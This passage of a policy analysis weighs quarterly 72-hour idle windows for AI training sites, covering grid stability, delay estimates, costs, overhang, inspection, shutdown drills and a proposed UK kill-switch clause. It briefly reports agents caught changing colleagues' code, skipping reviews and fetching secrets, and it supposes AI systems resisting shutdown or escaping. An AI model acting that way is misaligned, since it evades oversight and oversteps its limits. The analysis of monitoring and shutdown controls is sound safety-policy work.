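Ending the job all at once would be a mistake. The chips work in sync, so their power demand drops together when the job stops, even if they stay switched on. NERC warns that large sites can change their demand by hundreds of megawatts in seconds. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI have warned that such swings can physically damage grid equipment, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

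The operator should reduce power use gradually, at a rate agreed with the utility, either by stopping groups of machines one after another or by running dummy calculations and tapering them off. If the utility allowed a change of 20 megawatts a minute, a 300-megawatt site would need 15 minutes. The rule should start the 72-hour idle period after this reduction and permit dummy calculations until then. Power use falls less when customers' inference can take over the chips, but the operator can't count on enough customers wanting the chips.

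The site operator restarts in the reverse order, raising the load gradually, reloading the checkpoint and comparing the first training steps with those before the stop to check for machines that have come back with a fault. A sudden return can be harder on the grid than a sudden stop. If the grid operator shut down power plants when the demand disappeared, too few may be running when it comes back. NERC therefore wants utilities and large sites to agree in advance on how the sites will reconnect.

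Some operators will have tried a full stop before the first idle window. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued in May, asks utilities to test each site at full load and at no load, where possible, when the site enters service. It also asks grid planners to find out how fast each site can raise and lower its demand and how much of its work is training or inference. Utilities and planners had to report their progress by August but face no penalty for ignoring the recommendations.

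### What happened when data centers left the grid

An accident in July 2024 shows what can go wrong if many sites stop together. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that part of a high-voltage line failed at about 7 p.m. on 10 July. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, causing six brief voltage drops within 82 seconds. Nearby data centers switched to backup power, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. PJM locates the event in the territory of Dominion, Virginia's main utility. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, shows that the loss was spread across about 60 separate connections, which lost between 2 and 85 megawatts each.

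Many of the sites had a protection system that counts disturbances. After three in one minute, it typically switches the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at the third voltage drop and stayed off the grid for hours.

When demand suddenly disappears, power plants produce more than customers use, and the frequency of the current rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. In 2024 the frequency reached 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage, but NERC found no serious danger.

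The July 2026 accident was two and a half times as large. According to Wharton, who works for PJM, the frequency reached 60.092 hertz. Dominion's preliminary findings show that an initial loss of 2,970 megawatts of load raised the voltage, and that another 1,099 megawatts disconnected about a minute later. The grid recovered within nine minutes, inside the 30-minute limit, and the sites reconnected within half an hour.

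The frequency was still far below 60.5 hertz, the level under which NERC's standards generally forbid power plants on the eastern grid to disconnect. On the rough assumption that frequency rises in proportion to the demand lost, a sudden loss of about 20,000 megawatts would raise it to that level. High voltage in areas with many data centers is a more immediate concern, because one group of sites has already raised the voltage enough to force another off the grid.

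Both of these stops were unplanned. PJM's customers were using about 100,000 megawatts that morning in 2026, and demand normally changes by far more than 3,800 megawatts during a day. Grid operators can manage the normal changes because they happen over hours and can be forecast. An idle window would be dangerous if the law required every site to stop at midnight. Ten sites of 400 megawatts each would then remove 4,000 megawatts of demand at once, slightly more than the 2026 accident did. If each site instead reduced its demand by 20 megawatts a minute, the stop would take 20 minutes, and the grid operator could spread it out further by giving each site its own starting time.

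Binding standards are on the way but incomplete. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to federal regulators in November 2026 (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). NERC's first standards cover connection requirements and the data that sites must provide. Requirements to stay connected through brief voltage drops, which might have prevented both accidents, are expected in 2027. The California grid operator's proposal, *Large Load Technical Requirements* (CAISO, 2026), goes further and would limit how quickly sites change their demand, which matters most for an idle window. An idle-window law should require sites to follow a schedule from the grid operator, whether or not these standards are in force.

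### Stopping together or in turn

Idling all sites at once treats companies most equally, and the grid can manage it if the sites share the same 72 idle hours but reduce their load at different times beforehand. A site that stopped three hours before the last one would lose about 4% more time, and the order could rotate each quarter. The larger practical problem is that inspectors would have to visit every site in the same three days.

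Staggering the dates by site solves that problem, but it favours companies that can move work between sites over a smaller rival with one data center, which would have to stop completely.

It would be better to stagger by company. All of a company's sites would stop together, and it would be barred from renting machines elsewhere for training. Other companies would stop on different dates. Inspectors could then concentrate on one developer at a time, and the grid would lose less demand at once. Rivals would gain three days on the idle company, but each would also have to stop before the quarter ended. If the aim were to pause the whole industry at once, all companies would need the same window.

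Staggered dates could also help the grid. In October 2026, warm weather arrived while many power plants and lines in PJM's area were out of service for maintenance, and PJM had to ask their owners to postpone non-essential work. An idle window at such a time would free electricity for other customers. A regulator could place some windows in maintenance seasons, which are predictable even though nobody can forecast the weather a quarter ahead.

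## How much delay a window buys, and at what cost

The example rule removes 12 days of training a year from every covered site, but it does not delay every new model by 12 days, because developers keep adding chips and soon make up some of the lost training with the larger stock. The delay depends on how fast compute grows as well as on the idle share.

### A single shift of about a week

Suppose a company's compute grows at a continuous rate g, so that after t years it has e^(gt) times as much as at the start. If a share f of the year is idle, only (1 − f) of that compute is available for training. The company reaches each level of yearly training compute d years late, where d is the time in which growth makes up for the idle share:

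(1 − f) × e^(gd) = 1, which gives d = −ln(1 − f) ÷ g

*Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, puts growth in the compute used to train frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. That makes g equal to ln 5, or about 1.61. The example rule's idle share of 3.3% then causes a delay of 0.021 years, or 7.6 days. An idle share of 10% causes a delay of about 24 days, and 50% about 157 days. The last figure matches Epoch AI's doubling time of 5.2 months, because idling half the time halves the available compute, which takes one doubling to make up.

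Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which would put the example rule's delay between 6.8 and 8.8 days. These growth rates are for single training runs, and part of the growth comes from longer runs rather than more chips. Other measures of compute grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Slower growth means a longer delay, because the company takes longer to make up the loss.

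| Yearly growth in compute | Delay at 3.3% idle (example rule) | Delay at 10% idle | Delay at 50% idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (frontier training runs) | 7.6 days | 24 days | 157 days |
| 4-fold (OpenAI's total compute) | 8.8 days | 28 days | 183 days |
| 2.5-fold (AI chips sold worldwide) | 13.3 days | 42 days | 276 days |

The delay does not build up from year to year. A company that would have reached a given level of yearly training compute on 1 March reaches it on about 8 March. It reaches five times that level, due a year later, about a week late as well. After four years its sites have been idle for 48 days in total, but the company is still only 7.6 days behind because its compute still grows fivefold a year. If progress depends on all the compute a company has used so far, rather than on one year's supply, the delay starts at zero, reaches about 6 days after the first year and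 levels off at 7.6 days.

A longer delay requires a larger idle share, which soon takes up most of the year. At fivefold annual growth, sites must be idle 12.5% of the time for a delay of one month and 80% of the time for a delay of one year. Anthropic postponed pretraining of one model by six weeks, more than five times the delay the example rule would produce.

### Winning the time back

The formula assumes companies do nothing in response. The obvious response is to buy more chips, much as fishing fleets bought more powerful boats when regulators shortened their seasons. A company that loses 3.3% of its training time needs 3.4% more chips to do the same training in the remaining time, which amounts to placing its orders 7.6 days earlier.

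That is a small purchase for this industry. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading American developers together used chips equivalent to about 6.1 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, so an extra 3.4% would have been about 210,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the five developers had quadrupled their compute since 2025, the extra chips would be less than half of what Broadcom shipped that quarter.

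Money is probably not the obstacle either, since a case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Construction time might be, because a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. If a rule took effect sooner, companies would have to rent capacity or fit more chips into existing buildings.

A window causes more delay when chips are scarce. In 2026, the leading developers could still outbid other buyers for the extra chips needed to make up the lost hours. Epoch AI points out that these developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. It expects that share to rise a great deal within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the industry makes.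 At that point they could not all buy 3.4% more, so they could not make up the lost hours. Their compute would also grow more slowly, which would push the delay towards the 13 days in the last row of the table.

A company might be able to make up the lost training time without buying anything. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. At a site with that division, a window frees half the chips for 72 hours. The company can move inference from other days in the quarter onto those chips, and train on the capacity this frees on those days. Moving about 3.3% of the quarter's inference into the window would recover all the lost training time. The company can't delay answers to customers who need them immediately, but it can often delay tests of finished models and large batch jobs. The chips would also have to suit both kinds of work.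 A legislator could block this only by limiting the share of compute that goes to training on ordinary days, which would turn the rule into an inference floor.

Researchers could also spend the window looking for better algorithms. A note in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives reasons to doubt that a laboratory barred from larger runs would make much extra progress this way. Its staff would probably already have been making any progress that came easily, and some improvements only become useful at larger scale. The argument concerns long restrictions. Over three days, staff would mostly bring forward work they had to do anyway, which would shorten the delay slightly without adding any progress.

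AI systems would keep working too if the rule let companies use their own models internally. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Agents could write code throughout a window and have experiments ready to start when it ended.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Heavy use of AI in research could also make the formula's estimate too low, because a lost day delays both the next model and the faster research that model would have made possible.

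Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this feedback into an equation. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and the paper is a theoretical preprint with no other author. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field:

speed of progress = φ(F) × √(x × K)

K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it uses to make models more capable. Because of the square root, quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed. φ(F) is the help researchers get from AI, which grows tenfold between the two milestones. At full speed, a company takes 18 months to get from the first milestone to the second, with about 15 months for the first half of the scale and only 3 for the second half.

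Gan does not model short recurring windows, but the equation can be applied to the example rule. If all capability research stops for 3.3% of the time, the 18 months become about 18.4, a delay of 11 days. The company loses 18 days of research but makes up about a week of that because its compute keeps growing. Nine months in, the company is less than 0.01 behind on the capability scale. On the day it would otherwise have finished, it is at about 0.89. The same rule therefore holds back capability far more in the last months, when AI Futures Project thinks delay is most valuable.

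This estimate is still only a week and a half, and it is probably too high for a rule that lets AI agents keep working. It also assumes that the company does not buy extra chips. Compounding mainly increases the delay from long stops. If the compute is idle for half of every year, the same equation gives a delay of 8.6 months, compared with about 5 from the simple formula.

### The overhang argument

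Critics often claim that pauses make later progress faster and more dangerous, because unused capacity builds up in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the standard case, in which a government bans all progress in AI for five years and then lifts the ban completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so developers can immediately train with far more compute than before, and several years of progress happen quickly. The argument requires all four of its premises to be true.

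The capacity has to build up during the restriction, which is plausible for a five-year ban. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, so after five years the same budget would buy about seven times as much computing. But in a three-day window, even fivefold yearly growth adds only 1.3%. The idle hours are also lost, because unused chip time can't be stored for later.

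Developers also have to be able to use the new capacity quickly. AI Impacts compares two simple models of progress. In one, a laboratory that resumes work soon catches up to where it would have been. In the other, it continues at its old rate from where it stopped, so a one-month pause leaves it permanently a month behind. Actual progress would fall somewhere between the two, and AI Impacts does not claim to know where. It suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, a laboratory cannot jump ahead just by switching on more chips.

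Developers would probably not catch up fully after a long pause. They learn from each run, so a very large one would go better if they had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Progress also brings in revenue, investment, staff, data and better research tools, which help produce the next model. A laboratory would miss much of this if it stopped training for years, but almost none of it if it stopped for three days, and its products would keep earning money if inference continued.

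The delay formula relies on the catch-up model, since it treats compute as the only thing that matters. If progress merely resumed at its old rate, the example rule would add 12 days of delay every year, for a total of 48 days after four years. The more someone worries about overhang, therefore, the less delay they should expect from a window.

A third premise is that the restriction ends suddenly or that companies find a way round it. If a limit stays in force and nobody can evade it, unused capacity does no harm. According to AI Impacts, a limit might end abruptly because it expires without renewal, a condition for lifting it is met, courts strike it down, or a government repeals it after a shock such as a rival's sudden advance. AI Impacts advises legislators to plan what follows a ceiling on training compute, for instance by raising the ceiling gradually. An idle window ends abruptly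 four times a year by design, but each ending releases only the usual amount of compute. Repealing the rule would raise available training time by 3.4%. If the rule had kept sites idle half the time, repeal would double available training time overnight, and a gradual phase-out would be sensible.

Finally, late and fast progress has to be worse than the same progress spread evenly. AI Impacts thinks it probably is and, like AI Futures Project, would rather have the extra time when models are close to dangerous. Steady progress also gives auditors and the public longer to adapt. How much worse a jump would be depends partly on how much powerful models help with safety research. Two years of progress in one leap would be alarming on almost any view, but a jump of 1.3% is smaller than a normal week's growth.

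AI Impacts concludes that people who oppose slowing AI because of overhang often greatly overstate the argument. The argument does not apply at all to some measures, such as making compute more expensive. A permanent idle window is closer to one of those measures than to a ban, because it makes training cost about 3.4% more per unit of compute for as long as it lasts. The search for similar cases in other technologies found no examples of overhang, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because AI Impacts doubts that any close historical parallel exists.

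AI Futures Project takes the problem seriously for international agreements lasting years, and calls the unused compute "dry tinder" that could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. In its plan for such an agreement, each side threatens to destroy the other's compute. The group considers this less important for rules within one country, which would not last as long.

A reader commenting on the AI Impacts article describes a different kind of overhang. The reader estimates that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 GPUs to train but only about 8 to run. If rules limit training while the number of chips keeps growing, an escaped AI system would have more and more machines to run on. An idle window would not prevent this, because it limits how companies use their chips but not how many chips exist.

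### Gan's agreement clock

Compute growth can also weaken a long pause while it is still in force. Gan considers two countries that agree to stop making their models more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either could secretly restart capability work, which Gan calls a breakout. The other country's response window is the time it has to discover this and restart its own program before it loses its position. The window gets shorter as the pause goes on, because a country that cheats later does so with more compute.

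The follower in the main example is six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up ideas from the leader, and this diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at the start. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. After a year of the pause it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the visible gap in capability has not changed.

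Whether the agreement can last depends on what each country gains from it. Gan scores keeping the agreement at 2.5 for each side before monitoring costs, an open race at 1.0, and a breakout that nobody answers in time at 3.2. A country caught cheating ends up in the race and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because its average payoff is then also 2.5.

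Inspectors have to achieve that 32% within the response window. If the window halves, they need to find breaches at twice the rate, which doubles the cost of monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. With the monitoring cost Gan has chosen, the countries reach that limit when the window is 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length after 18.9 months, and from then on at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

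The agreement lasts longer if the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors can verify it, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Both countries would then support the pause through month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring, without the extra safety research, extends the agreement to month 31.8, when too little time remains before the pause's scheduled end for a breakout to succeed. If the monitoring cost doubled, the countries would never agree to start.

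These dates are much less certain than figures given to a tenth of a month would normally be. Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control, and treats the monitoring cost as illustrative too. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the main date falls from 18.9 to 10.9 months. At the same monitoring cost, the agreement fails from the start if the follower has as much compute as the leader. The example also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that the leader's own chance to cheat stays fixed at 12 months.

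The results depend even more on whether a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it against the other before either had finished. A breakout is worth the risk only if it is, because in Gan's simulation a follower that cheats from the start and overtakes the paused leader still loses the race to the final milestone once the leader resumes. The safety benefit of a pause depends just as much on what happens after one country finishes. A 24-month mutual pause cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish ends the danger for both, but only from 99% to 79% if both carry on to the final milestone.

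The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. A limit that freezes capability but lets compute grow will need better monitoring as time passes. This mechanism has little bearing on a three-day window, because a follower several months behind cannot catch up before the leader's scheduled restart, even if nobody detects the breach. A company that cheated against an equally capable rival would get ahead at once, but by no more than three days of work. The mechanism would matter if legislators lengthened the windows to gain more delay, or if a country tried to turn an emergency stop into a pause lasting years.

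### What an idle day costs

Most of a data center's cost is equipment, which the owner must pay for even when it is idle. Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for the building and everything else. Assuming, in round numbers, that the hardware lasts five years and the rest fifteen, a one-gigawatt site loses about $19 million of its value every day.

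A fuller calculation also includes interest, maintenance, staff, taxes and electricity. Using newer prices, Epoch AI puts the total at $8.5 million a year for each megawatt, or about $23 million a day for a gigawatt. The total depends most on how long the chips last. It rises to about $36 million a day if they last three years and falls to about $19 million if they last seven.

Switching the site off saves very little of this cost. Epoch AI assumes that the machines draw 71% of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other equipment add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, which puts a day's power at about $1.6 million. After that saving, an idle day costs roughly $22 million, and the 12 idle days in the example rule cost about $260 million a year.

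Industry figures are similar. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the manufacturer Foxconn expects a site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion, with a yearly power bill of $1.3 billion and depreciation about six times as high. Depreciation would then be $21 million a day, and the power saved would be worth about $3.6 million a day, more than twice Epoch AI's figure but still a small part of the total.

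These sums are for a site that stops all work, but the example rule lets chips that are already serving customers keep running. If a site splits its compute evenly between training and inference, as OpenAI did across its whole fleet in 2025, the cost of unused chips falls to about $11 million a day, or $130 million a year. If customers use half of the chips freed from training, and pay enough to cover the cost of those chips, the loss falls to about $5 million a day, or $65 million a year. If customers use all of them, no equipment sits unused, and the company loses only the extra value it would have gained from training.

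It is hard to predict how many customers would rent capacity for only three days. Demand was strong enough in 2026 that SpaceX rented computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. But at a site that splits its chips evenly between training and inference, a window doubles the capacity available for inference, and if every company stopped training at once, they would all need extra customers at the same time. They would probably have to cut prices and sell the time in advance for work that can wait. Staggering the windows by company would put less spare capacity on the market at once. A site built only for training would have the most to lose, because it would have to find other uses for all its chips.

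Companies that train AI models often rent their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so they might have to pay for the idle hours unless their contracts said otherwise. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A 3.3% share of that is $1.6 billion, or about $800 million if half of the compute goes to research, as it did in 2025. The cost would be lower if OpenAI found customers for the spare chips.

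A company that added computing capacity to make up for the idle time would spend a similar amount. Adding 3.4% to a one-gigawatt site costs about $1.5 billion upfront, or $290 million a year, on Epoch AI's figures. That is modest for a developer already paying $8.5 billion a year to run the site, and many would probably pay it to get a week back. The rule would then raise the cost of training and increase demand for chips while causing almost no delay.

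## Windows for inspection and for practising a shutdown

A delay of about a week would not justify much expense, so the better case for an idle window is probably that it allows inspection and practice. Supporters could argue that inspectors learn more at a stopped site, that a company that has stopped before can stop again quickly, and that regular stops show whether the shutdown controls work. These arguments are plausible, but none of them directly justifies 72 hours without training each quarter.

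### Inspecting a stopped site

Some checks are easier when the machines are idle. Inspectors can open a rack, compare the chips' serial numbers with the operator's records, trace the cables between groups of machines and fit a meter without interrupting a training run. The engineers who normally look after the run also have time to answer questions.

But inspectors could do most of this at a working site. They can read logs, interview staff and count chips while training continues, and the operator can take one row of machines out of service at a time. Recent British proposals don't rely on stopping training either. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wants the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, to set safety standards for frontier systems, inspect them, and suspend any that fall short. His amendment, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments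 in Grand Committee* (2026), does not require developers to stop training for an inspection. The government later proposed its own powers to inspect AI companies and test their models. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticises these powers as very broad.

The example rule also suits inspection badly because it allows inference to continue. Chips serving customers stay busy for the whole 72 hours, so inspectors still can't open those racks. If inspectors need a whole hall switched off, the operator could shut down one hall at a time on any date.

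A stop can also expose problems that nobody was looking for, and American bank supervisors have relied on this for decades. In December 1996 guidance, the Federal Reserve advised banks to keep staff in sensitive posts, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year. It reasoned that most frauds and embezzlements need the wrongdoer's continual presence. The absence should last long enough for pending transactions to clear, and a colleague, who may notice irregularities, should do the absent person's work. The bank should also cut off the absent person's remote access and make sure that nobody carries out their instructions. Small banks may rotate duties instead.

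Most of the evidence for this comes from banks where the control was missing or weak. John Rusnak, who hid $691 million of currency-trading losses at the Maryland bank Allfirst until 2002, could trade on holiday from a portable terminal. Jérôme Kerviel, whose concealed trades cost Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008, had taken only four days off in the previous year. Surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners have found smaller losses at organisations that require leave or rotate duties, but those organisations probably have better controls of other kinds too. In 2021 India's central bank tightened its own rule, telling banks to send staff in sensitive posts on leave for at least 10 working days each year, in one spell and without warning.

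A trader's absence exposes a fraud because payments fall due and somebody else has to explain them. The comparison with AI training is weak in this important respect, because a secret training run has no such deadlines. The developer can save a checkpoint, leave the machines clean for three days and then carry on.

The bank rule fits AI agents better. If a company locked its internal agents out of its systems for a few days and had people do their work, staff might find jobs that nobody had ordered, or activity that continued when every agent was supposed to be off. The example rule would not require such a lockout because it allows inference. It is also unclear whether a stop would reveal more than constant monitoring does. In *Cyber security*, Miller describes how his company, HelmGuard, monitored its own agents as they worked and caught them changing colleagues' code and skipping required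 reviews, usually 50 to 100 steps into a task. It also caught one trying to fetch secrets from a live system.

### Practising a stop

A company will probably get faster at shutting down training with practice. On the first attempt, staff have to find out who may give the order, which customers share the machines and which jobs will restart automatically. Software that restarts jobs after a crash may also restart one that somebody ended on purpose, which is easy to overlook and much better to discover in a drill than in an emergency.

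An announced idle window is not much like an emergency, because everyone has months to prepare. The developer saves a checkpoint, the utility agrees to a gradual reduction in power, and the most experienced engineers are on duty. In a real emergency, the order might arrive at three in the morning, the company might dispute it, and the dangerous system might be resisting shutdown.

A regulator can make a drill more realistic by keeping the date secret, sometimes choosing the night shift, and including inference as well as training. A gradual reduction in power may be too slow in a crisis, but a sudden one could disturb the grid, so the operator could test an instant cut-off in one hall at a time. An AI system that resists shutdown is harder to imitate, although a company could have a team of agents try to keep a harmless job running while staff tried to end it.

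A shutdown drill tests only the controls the operator uses. If engineers end the job with their everyday command, the drill won't show whether the emergency cut-off works when that command fails. The regulator should therefore choose the control, and record how long the stop took after the order arrived, which jobs kept running and which restarted. A single successful drill would be weak evidence, but a series at different sites and hours would be useful.

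Operators can also prepare for a known date so thoroughly that the test means little. During scheduled inspections in 1991 and 1992, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) secretly pumped air into the containment vessel of a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi so it would pass a leak test. The deception came to light only in 2002, when the government ordered TEPCO to shut the reactor for a year. An AI company could similarly move difficult jobs elsewhere before a drill or station extra engineers at the site for the day.

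### The British shutdown clause

British legislators have come close to proposing compulsory drills of this kind. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for protecting the computer systems behind essential services. Eleven other MPs, from Labour, the Conservatives and elsewhere, supported his clause. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the work that ControlAI, the campaign group behind the idea, did with him. Clement-Jones later proposed a revised version in the House of Lords with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding.

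Neither version would create the power immediately. Sobel's text, published as UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State, a government minister, order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system it hosts. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important computer network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that this had created a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order.

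The two versions treat training differently. Sobel's applies only if the AI system responsible is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so a model that escaped during training would probably not count. Clement-Jones's also covers a system "operating from data centres", which seems to include an unreleased model. The minister could then shut the whole data centre, but could not order the model alone to be shut down, because that power applies only to systems already deployed on a substantial scale.

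Both versions apply only after something has gone wrong. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, has said the clause would also help if the government believed somebody was developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The text supports this only if the system has already compromised a network. It mentions superintelligent AI only as one of the subjects the minister would have to cover in reports to Parliament every six months.

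The clause does require rehearsals, as Computer Weekly reports. Any regulations creating the power would have to make data-center operators install the equipment needed to obey an order, provide secure channels for the minister to reach them, and hold "regular emergency exercises". Clement-Jones would extend these duties to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, and anyone who failed to comply could go to prison for up to two years.

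Neither text specifies how often the exercises should take place or how long they should last. Operators would not have to record the results or switch anything off, so a rehearsal by telephone might be enough. New Clause 11, a separate proposal in the same Commons debate, was better on this point because it would have required essential services and their suppliers to test their systems periodically, document the results and any repairs, and give the records to a regulator on request. The clause is printed in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

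The clause also gives operators less protection than the press coverage suggests. The minister would only have to give written notice of action already taken. This duty and the right to go to the High Court both belong to a separate power, under which officials could close premises or switch off systems themselves if they thought an operator was breaking the rules. A company that obeyed a shutdown order has no clear right to notice or a court challenge, although Computer Weekly reports that operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown in court. In Clement-Jones's version, the cross-reference also mistakenly points to the subsection on criminal penalties instead of the one on officials' powers.

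The Commons debated Sobel's clause on 16 June 2026 but passed the bill without it. A Lords committee considered the bill on 1 and 3 September (UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). Clement-Jones called his version a "vital safety net" to be used only as a last resort (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). On 19 October the government proposed a different amendment, meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). By late November the Lords had added a clause on AI agents and MPs had debated the bill again. Miller describes that clause as a power to gather information after a company loses oversight or control of an agent. He doesn't mention a shutdown power, so the bill probably still contains neither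 Sobel's power nor the drills.

Even if Parliament adopted the clause, British drills would cover only part of the problem. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the idea but pointed to the country's dependence on foreign technology. A successful drill at a British site would be little evidence that anyone could stop the same model at a data center in Texas.

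### Japan's reactors

Japan has long required operators to shut down their nuclear reactors for periodic inspections. Before the Fukushima disaster, a reactor could normally run for no more than 13 months between inspections, which often took several months. A 2009 reform allowed qualifying reactors to run for up to 18 months, and eventually 24, but 13 months was still the usual limit in 2011.

It is hard to show that these frequent stops made the reactors safer. They let engineers examine parts they cannot reach while a reactor is running, which is a stronger reason for a stop than most AI inspectors would have. But TEPCO still cheated, and equipment inspections did not correct its underestimate of how high a tsunami could be. The stops were also expensive. Japanese reactors produced about two-thirds of their maximum output in 2010, compared with roughly nine-tenths in the United States,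 where reactors usually run for 18 to 24 months between refuelling stops. Earthquake damage explains part of that gap.

Since April 2020, Japan has relied more on inspecting plants while they are running. Operators are now mainly responsible for the periodic checks, and government inspectors can visit and look at records at any time. The plants still shut down regularly, but the regulator no longer depends on those shutdowns to see what is happening.

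After the disaster in March 2011, Japan's inspection calendar led to a nationwide nuclear shutdown that nobody had planned. The earthquake and tsunami stopped some of the country's 54 reactors, and the prime minister asked the owner of the Hamaoka plant to close it, but most of the others kept running until their next inspection and then stayed shut. In July 2011 the government announced that reactors would have to pass new safety assessments before restarting. In practice utilities also waited for the consent of local leaders, although no statute gave those leaders a veto. On 5 May 2012 the last working reactor, Tomari 3, stopped for inspection, leaving Japan without nuclear power for the first time since 1970.

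Two reactors at Ohi restarted that July and ran until September 2013, when they stopped for their next inspections. Japan then produced no nuclear power until August 2015, when a reactor at Sendai became the first to restart under new safety standards. By the end of 2024 only 14 reactors had restarted.

No law had ordered the whole fleet to close. The periodic inspections were enough, because once a reactor had stopped for one, officials had to decide whether to reopen it instead of whether to close a working reactor. After a disaster, reopening was much harder to defend. The same could happen to AI training if a serious accident took place shortly before an idle window. Officials could prolong the stop without a new law if the existing rule let them withhold permission to restart.

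People who want a long pause may see this as an advantage of idle windows. I expect AI companies would see it too, and would fight any rule that gave officials that power. Companies already covered by such a rule would have a reason to hide faults from inspectors, since admitting one might close the site for months. The Japanese shutdown may well have been justified, because the disaster exposed serious weaknesses in the old safety standards. But a legislator who wants an indefinite pause in AI training should propose one openly, with conditions for ending it.

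### Dates, length and restarting

Inspections and shutdown drills need different rules. Inspectors need to know the date in advance so they can bring the right staff and equipment, and they need a few days at a large site, but they rarely need the whole site to stop. A drill should be unannounced and should stop everything, including inference, for only a few hours.

Suppose each site had one six-hour drill a quarter, which nobody has proposed either. Each site would lose 24 hours a year, or 0.3% of its time, compared with 3.3% under the example rule. Based on the earlier estimate for a fully idle day, this would cost a one-gigawatt site about $22 million a year in unused equipment, plus the cost to customers who lost their service. Hospitals and other essential users would need a backup at another site, which they ought to have anyway.

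A shutdown drill cannot be a complete surprise, because the grid operator has to know when a large site will reduce its demand. The regulator could tell the grid operator the date in confidence and give the site an hour's notice. If that proved too disruptive at first, the regulator could begin with announced drills and shorten the notice each year. It should sometimes send the order to the night shift, because drills that always test the best-prepared team would overstate the site's readiness.

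Everyone who would have to act in an emergency should attend the drill: the site owner, the developer renting the machines, the utility, and the official with the authority to order a real shutdown. Officials need the practice too, since the secure channels in the British clause would be of little use if the minister's staff had never tried them. An independent inspector should time the shutdown and keep the record, because a company has an incentive to grade its own drill too favourably.

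The rule should guarantee the right to restart at a fixed time after either kind of stop, without anyone's permission. Sobel and Clement-Jones would require incident reports and repairs before a site could resume work after a real emergency shutdown, with no deadline for officials to accept them. That may be reasonable when a dangerous system has caused damage, but it would be a bad rule after a drill. An inspector who found a serious fault should have to use a separate power to keep the site closed. The order should specify the fault, the machines affected and what would fix it, and should expire within days unless a court extended it. Otherwise training should resume on schedule, even if the inspectors have not finished their report.

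## The maintenance exemption

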